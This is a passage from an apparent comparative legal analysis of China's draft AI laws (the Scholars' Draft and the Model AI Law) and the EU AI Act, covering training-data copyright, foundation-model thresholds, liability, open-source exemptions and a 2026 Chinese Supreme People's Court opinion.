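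Cheng explains the exception by citing research that Chinese companies train their models mostly on foreign open-source datasets because copyright keeps them from using commercial collections and academic databases. Euronews (2023) published an opinion piece that praised China's draft rules on generative AI for forbidding the use of infringing data and criticized the EU for requiring only a summary of copyrighted training data. The Scholars' Draft would make China's rules more favorable to developers.

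The EU's equivalent, in its 2019 copyright directive, lets commercial developers copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the right. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft doesn't let owners opt out. An illustrator could object only by arguing that the training failed one of the three conditions, for instance because the model's pictures replaced paid commissions. The article requires developers to mark the data source conspicuously, but it doesn't specify how to do this for a model trained on billions of items.

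Article 36 also allows copyright or patent protection for AI-generated content that meets the usual legal conditions, depending on how much the user contributed. The user owns the rights unless the user and provider agree otherwise by contract. The EU AI Act has no rule on this.

### Foundation models and general AI

The foundation-model class is the part of critical AI closest to the EU AI Act. When the European Commission designates models with systemic risk, it must consider their parameters and number of users as well as the Act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations (Annex XIII). Article 50 of the Scholars' Draft uses the same three factors but gives no figures. EU negotiators had agreed on the threshold three months before the Scholars' Draft appeared, so the drafters could have borrowed the idea. They could also have taken it from the 2023 American executive order on AI, which used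 a computing threshold too. Cheng discusses the order alongside the EU AI Act.

The procedures differ more than the criteria. A company in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets or will meet the threshold, whereas a Chinese company would wait for the regulator to notify it. If the draft's Article 50 requires all three factors together, it would not cover a very powerful model with few users.

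Article 77 may fill part of this gap. It requires developers of general AI to make it safe through "value alignment" (making a system's behavior fit human values) and other technical means, to assess its safety regularly and to report the results. Article 94 defines general AI as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in many fields, which plausibly covers today's large models, although the English translation uses "AGI", a term that suggests a future system with human-level abilities. If today's models are covered, these duties would apply without any threshold or notice.

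The EU AI Act is more specific about testing. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to run adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 77 of the Scholars' Draft does not specify what the assessment must include.

### Exclusions and special uses

Article 95 excludes personal and family use, scientific research, and free and open-source AI, and leaves military AI to the Central Military Commission. Han Xuzhi, one of the drafters, cites both Article 72 of the Personal Information Protection Law and the EU AI Act as precedents for excluding personal and family use. The phrase "personal or family affairs" comes from the Chinese law. Article 2 of the EU AI Act refers to "personal non-professional activity" and exempts only the individual user, so the company that supplies the system must still comply.

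Han rejected the EU's focus on placing products on the market, arguing that this test belongs in product liability law. The Scholars' Draft therefore covers commercial development from the start, unlike the EU AI Act. The draft's military clause resembles Article 54 of the Data Security Law, which also leaves rules on protecting military data to the Central Military Commission. The EU's exclusion is wider because it also covers national security.

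A separate chapter regulates nine uses or types of AI, including general AI (Article 77). Government bodies, courts and doctors may use AI decisions only as a reference. The rule for courts is close to the EU's approach, which classes judicial AI as high-risk and requires human oversight. The rule for government bodies is stricter than the EU's, since the draft's Article 69 appears to rule out even a simple administrative decision made entirely by software.

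The Scholars' Draft and the EU AI Act set overlapping limits on social credit. Article 76 of the draft allows AI scoring that aims to improve credit quality and risk management, if it does not infringe equal access to public services or other rights. Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans scoring people on their behavior or personal characteristics when this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to harm in an unrelated context. Ordinary credit scoring is legal in the EU, though it counts as high-risk. A Chinese score that kept someone out of a public hospital because of unpaid debts would probably violate both texts. The EU ban gives officials clearer tests than Article 76, which leaves them to decide which "other legitimate rights" a score infringes.

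At least one drafter wanted firmer prohibitions. Yang Jianjun wrote in the Beihang collection that the law should forbid certain evaluations of people based on their biometric data and prevent social scoring and emotion detection at work and in education. The EU bans similar practices. Yang also advised Chinese legislators to pay close attention to the EU's limits on facial recognition in public places. The Scholars' Draft only requires biometric uses to be necessary and gives preference to other methods that would work as well.

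### Who pays for harm

The Scholars' Draft includes rules on AI liability, and how much a victim must prove depends on the type of AI. The EU has no separate law on AI liability, because in 2025 the Commission withdrew the one it had proposed in 2022.

For ordinary AI, Article 85 makes a provider liable if its product causes harm and the provider has breached its duties under the law. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault. The Model AI Law puts this burden of proof on every developer and provider. Article 86 of the Scholars' Draft makes users liable for their own fault.

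Suppose a start-up builds a voice-cloning app on another company's proprietary model, and a customer uses the app to defraud a pensioner. The customer is liable. The start-up shares liability if it knew or should have known about the fraud and did nothing. If it instead failed to act in time after the victim notified it, it shares liability only for the additional harm (Article 87). These rules adapt the Civil Code's provisions for internet platforms. Under Article 90, the model company shares liability only if it also knew or should have known about the fraud and failed to act, and it would be exempt even then if its model were open-source.

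Article 88 preserves claims against producers and sellers of defective products. Article 89 allows punitive damages when someone knew of a significant safety risk but took no action, and the circumstances are serious. The Civil Code's general rule on defective products allows them only in cases of death or serious damage to health, so the Scholars' Draft makes punitive damages easier to obtain.

### Zhang Linghan and the "Brussels effect"

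The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Companies may adopt EU standards worldwide because making separate products for different markets costs more, and foreign legislators may copy EU laws. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, warns that people use the term loosely, and treats the direct application of EU law to foreign companies as a separate effect. Chinese companies that sell AI in Europe must follow the EU AI Act whatever China enacts, and Shanghai International Studies University (2026) has written a guide to the EU rules for companies expanding abroad. These facts are little evidence of whether Chinese legislators will copy the Act.

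Cheng described the Brussels effect to Global Times as a way for the EU to gain bargaining power. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024) argue that competition from Chinese regulation, backed by the strength of China's industry, could block that effect in AI. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, also doubts that the Act will become a global standard.

Other Chinese scholars favor selective borrowing. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) draw on the EU AI Act to recommend a law with general and specific parts, adapted to Chinese conditions. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) argues that the Act is too complex to serve as a complete template and recommends individual tools such as phased implementation and supervised testing. The Scholars' Draft fits this pattern, since Article 66 provides for supervised pilots with possible relief from liability.

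Zhang Linghan's position has moved further from a single comprehensive law. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang recommended "reasonable" use of foreign law and a statute of general provisions aimed at development. In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), Zhang presented China's "small, fast and targeted" rules as an alternative to "single-framework legislative models". The examples run from rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 to rules on human-like chatbots in 2026, each responding to a problem that had already appeared. Zhang still expects a more comprehensive law eventually, so the article does not abandon the Scholars' Draft, but it makes such a law seem less urgent.

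This is close to the official view at the time. MLex's *China treads carefully on AI legislation amid US rivalry* (2024) reported that unnamed Chinese regulators were reluctant to copy the EU's risk-based approach in full. Better evidence came the following spring from Zhou Guangquan, vice-chair of the legislature's Constitution and Law Committee, which reviews bills. According to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025), Zhou saw no urgent need for a comprehensive law and was reluctant to draw on the EU's approach.

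Version 2.0 of China's official AI governance framework classifies risks by application, level of intelligence and scale, according to ISACA, an association of technology auditors. The Scholars' Draft uses similar factors to identify critical AI.

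## Open-source AI in the two drafts and the EU AI Act

When a company publishes a model's trained parameters, anyone can download, run and change the model. The company often cannot tell who its users are and cannot cut them off, so duties written for companies that sell a service fit it badly.

Article 16 of the Model AI Law, version 1.0, encourages universities, research institutes and companies to build open-source platforms and communities, but the law's permits and duties apply to open and closed models alike. A university group that released a foundation model would have to meet all the special duties in Article 43, including the requirement for an outside supervisory body. Qiheng Chen criticized this equal treatment in Webster and Zhou's forum, arguing that open models may come from researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance work, and that such models spread knowledge and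 put competitive pressure on dominant firms.

The CASS team had a precedent in the European Parliament's position of June 2023, which exempted open-source components from most of the EU AI Act but excluded foundation models from the exemption.

### The Model AI Law after version 1.0

Version 2.0 added rules on open source. The economist Liu Gang, quoted in Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024), welcomed the draft's proposals for open-source communities and guidelines for companies. Version 1.0 already supported the communities, so the more important additions were financial support and limits on liability. According to Kazeeva's *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026), which quotes the main provisions, version 3.0 kept these rules and changed only their article numbers. The article numbers below are from version 3.0.

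Article 18 encourages open-source platforms, projects and foundations. Article 25 encourages government bodies and state-owned companies to buy open-source AI that meets national standards. Article 26 provides for tax relief on open-source research and development, such as "super-deductions", which let a company deduct more than it spent. The AI regulator would set the details. It would also guide open-source communities (Article 63) and write separate compliance guidelines for open-source developers (Article 68).

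Article 83 limits liability in two ways. People who provide "certain code modules" for AI development on a free and open-source basis bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose the modules' functions and risks. For people who provide AI itself on that basis, liability "may be mitigated or waived" if they can show they have a compliance system that meets national standards and have taken matching safety measures.

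Article 83 only partly addresses Chen's concern. A student who publishes a data-cleaning script only has to describe it honestly, but a laboratory that publishes a whole model must prove that it has a compliance system. Chen thought researchers lacked the resources for that kind of work, though a company the size of Alibaba could do it easily. The article also doesn't specify how much it reduces liability. It doesn't mention permits either, so an open model on the negative list would apparently still need a permit.

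Version 3.0 added a definition of open-source AI in Article 90. It covers systems released to the public under open-source licences, with core elements such as model weights (the main trained parameters) in accessible form. Depending on the technology, developers must also supply "appropriately disclosed" training data, full descriptions of the parameters, or safety and compliance documents. The release must be open enough for others to reuse the model, run it locally and modify it. Kazeeva defends this flexibility because open models differ in how much they disclose, but developers would struggle to know in advance whether they had disclosed enough.

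The other addition, which MLex also reported, concerns copyright. Article 21 lets developers of open-source foundation models train on lawfully obtained works without permission or payment, unless the owner has explicitly refused, though it encourages them to compensate owners. The EU's copyright directive allows training on much the same conditions and does not limit this to open models, so Kazeeva's contrast between Article 21 and a European tendency to prohibit such training is too strong.

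### The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026

One of these rules now has a close counterpart in an opinion the Supreme People's Court issued on 7 September 2026 on how Chinese courts should handle AI disputes. According to the court's announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the opinion applies existing statutes such as the Civil Code.

Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) describes two rules on open-source software. Under the general rule, courts should consider the licence's type and restrictions, the developer's safety measures and how much the developer disclosed, then grant "appropriate" relief from liability. The second rule covers developers and providers who supply some of the code modules needed for AI software free of charge and as open source, and who publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks. If someone else's use of the modules infringes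 a third party's rights, the court may find the supplier not liable.

The second rule follows the first part of Article 83 almost phrase by phrase. The court may have taken it from the Model AI Law, or both may share a source. The court's version is more cautious because it lets judges refuse the exemption and covers only liability for infringement, whereas "legal liability" in Article 83 could also include administrative penalties.

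According to Yicai, court officials argued in a commentary published the same day that suppliers of free open-source software should owe a lower duty of care because they do not profit from licensing it and generally cannot control how others use it. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University gave similar reasons in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判"标尺"！* (2026).

The opinion leaves two gaps for open models. Its specific exemption covers "code modules", and a file of trained parameters is not obviously code. The rules also appear in the part on intellectual property, so they may not help a developer when a model injures someone. Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion also leaves questions about copyright and model training unsettled. Article 21 of the Model AI Law therefore has no official counterpart yet.

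### Articles 90 and 95 of the Scholars' Draft

The Scholars' Draft goes much further than the Model AI Law. Article 19 promotes open-source platforms and projects, and encourages companies to publish source code and hardware designs. Article 95 exempts "free and open-source AI" from the law entirely. The exemption has no limit on a model's size or abilities and no exception for dangerous uses.

Article 90 exempts providers of open-source foundation models from shared liability for illegal uses of AI that others build on those models. If Article 95 already excludes open-source AI, this exemption seems unnecessary.

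The two articles may cover different models, because Article 95 applies only to AI that is also "free". In English this can mean free of charge (免费 in Chinese) or free to use and change (自由), and the Supreme People's Court used 免费 in its own rule. If Article 95 also means free of charge, as seems likely, Article 90 would protect companies that publish a model's parameters but charge for the licence. If it means free to use and change, the word adds little to "open-source", and the two articles still overlap.

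Article 90 could also matter when the original open model is free. If a company builds a closed product on it, the law applies to the product, and Article 90 stops a court from extending liability to the model's provider.

However, if the law does not apply to a free open model, its provider may also be unable to rely on Article 90. A victim could then sue under the Civil Code, which makes anyone who assists a wrongful act jointly liable. A company that gave its model away could therefore have less protection than one that charged for it. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, and adding a sentence that extends Article 90 to excluded models would fix it.

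Article 90 also requires developers of foundation models to sign an agreement or standard contract with those who build on them. It doesn't exempt open-source models from this duty. A licence that users accept when they download a model might be enough, but the draft is unclear on this.

### The EU's narrower exemptions

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5 or have transparency duties under Article 50. The Act places most of its duties on these excluded systems, so the exemption removes few duties and resembles Article 95 only superficially. An open-source spam filter, for example, is exempt, but it would have almost no duties even if it were closed-source.

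The Act has a separate exception for open general-purpose models. Under Article 53(2), their providers need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or supply information to companies that build on the model, but they must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 54(6) also excuses non-EU providers of open models from appointing a representative in the EU. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exception.

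Kazeeva argues that these exemptions have little practical value, because a model counts as open-source only if its provider discloses most of the information the exemptions cover. This argument is more convincing under the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition, which requires detailed information about training data, than under the EU's test. The EU AI Act does not require an open model's provider to publish its energy use or the computing power used in training, both of which are part of the technical documentation that other providers must prepare. Kazeeva also argues that foreign companies benefit most, because they do not have to appoint a representative in the EU. These would include Chinese companies that publish open models below the systemic-risk level.

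The Act's list of definitions does not include "open-source", but Article 53(2) sets criteria for it. The licence must let others access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Recital 102, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, has similar wording. Under Recital 103, components that a provider sells or otherwise monetizes do not qualify for the exemptions.

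The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 apply this test strictly. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with a very large number of users to obtain separate permission. The guidelines accept narrow, proportionate restrictions for safety reasons. A provider may also sell optional services, as long as people can fully use the model without them.

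Article 25(4) contains a further exemption. It requires suppliers to high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical help the provider needs, but exempts those who publish tools and components, other than general-purpose models, under an open-source licence.

### One released model under three laws

Suppose a company in Hangzhou trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and publishes the model's parameters free of charge under a permissive license. A firm in Wuhan adapts the model to detect tumors in chest scans and sells the product to hospitals in China and the EU. The product misses a tumor, and the patient's treatment starts too late.

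| | Scholars' Draft | Model AI Law 3.0 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou company | No duties, if Article 95 applies | Permit, if the model is on the negative list | Full duties for a model with systemic risk |
| Wuhan firm | Medical licences, risk assessment, possible critical-AI duties | Permit, if the product is on the negative list | High-risk duties from August 2028 |
| Claim against the Hangzhou company | Exempt under Article 90, unless Article 95 displaces it | Liability may fall if it meets the conditions in Article 83 | Left to other laws |

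Under the Scholars' Draft, the Hangzhou company needs no safety assessment before release, although a closed model of the same size could count as critical AI. The Wuhan firm sells its product, so it cannot rely on Article 95. It must monitor for vulnerabilities in the open-source software it uses (Article 41), and doctors may use the product's findings only as a reference (Article 72). Regulators could classify the product as critical AI because it affects patients' lives, and the firm would then have to prove it was not at fault. The hospital is liable for any fault of its own. The patient could also bring a product liability claim against the "producer" (Article 88), but the draft does not specify whether this includes the company behind the underlying model.

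The result under the Model AI Law depends heavily on decisions that regulators have not made: whether the negative list includes large models or medical products and, in version 3.0, what computing threshold defines a "foundation model". The Hangzhou company has released a complete model, so it would have to meet the stricter conditions in Article 83. Article 43 of version 1.0 would require the company to stop serving businesses that seriously break the law, but it cannot do this once they have downloaded the model.

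Under the EU AI Act, the Hangzhou company loses its open-source exemptions because a model of this size is presumed to pose systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, appoint an EU representative and document the model for the authorities and for firms like the one in Wuhan. It must also report serious incidents, though it may never learn that the tumor detector exists. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the two companies, but the Act does not specify how a developer can make one with someone it doesn't know who downloads the model.

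The Wuhan firm's product is a medical device that needs third-party assessment, so it is high-risk whether or not its code is open. The firm is normally responsible only for this system. Under the Commission's guidelines, it would also become the provider of a general-purpose model if its changes used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The patient's claim for compensation in the EU falls under other laws. The EU's new product liability directive covers software in products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The Wuhan firm cannot use this exclusion, and the Hangzhou company might not qualify either if it released the model to promote its business.

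### How broad should an exemption be?

Supporters of a broad exemption expect open models to make AI cheaper and more widely available. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) argues that small open models reduce training and operating costs and let ordinary workers use and adapt AI. Kazeeva adds that many Chinese companies choose open models because closed ones are expensive and would require them to share sensitive data with a supplier. Liability could discourage people from releasing such models. A commentary in Beijing News, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026), argues that strict liability would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large companies.

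Zhu, He and colleagues (2025) defend exemptions in *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, a policy article in *Science*. According to Kazeeva's summary, they describe a "presumptive" exemption for open-source AI, including the most advanced models, as one of six pillars of China's approach. The other pillars include an exemption for research, quick court decisions on AI disputes, and testing that moves gradually from closed environments to real conditions.

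The ten authors include Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, who led the two drafts, so the leaders agree at least on the principle. The published record of version 3.0 lists Zhou and four of the other authors among its creators. China had no AI statute containing such an exemption when the article appeared in October 2025, so the authors were at least partly describing proposals, including their own. Some of the authors also represented Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish open models and would benefit from the exemption.

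The main objection is that nobody can recall an open model once it is released. If a closed model proves useful for cyberattacks, its provider can block users or withdraw it, but copies of an open model remain in use, and users can remove its safeguards. Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024) recounts that during the EU negotiations, lawmakers heard some people warn of security problems from unrestricted release and others warn that regulation would stifle innovation.

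Some lawyers also reject special treatment for open-source AI in principle. Choi's *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* compares such treatment to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from liability for harm they cause. In China, *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), a journal article on AI product liability, concludes that the law does not need a separate open-source defence.

The Chinese court officials' argument about control is weaker for powerful models than for code modules. A company that publishes a model cannot control its later use, but it chose to give up that control and could have tested the model first. Lawmakers could therefore protect developers from liability for what others do with a model and still require tests before release. The Scholars' Draft removes both burdens for free open-source models of any size, while the EU keeps the testing duty for models with systemic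 risk. Article 83 of the Model AI Law is closer to the EU approach because it makes relief for a complete model depend on safety measures.
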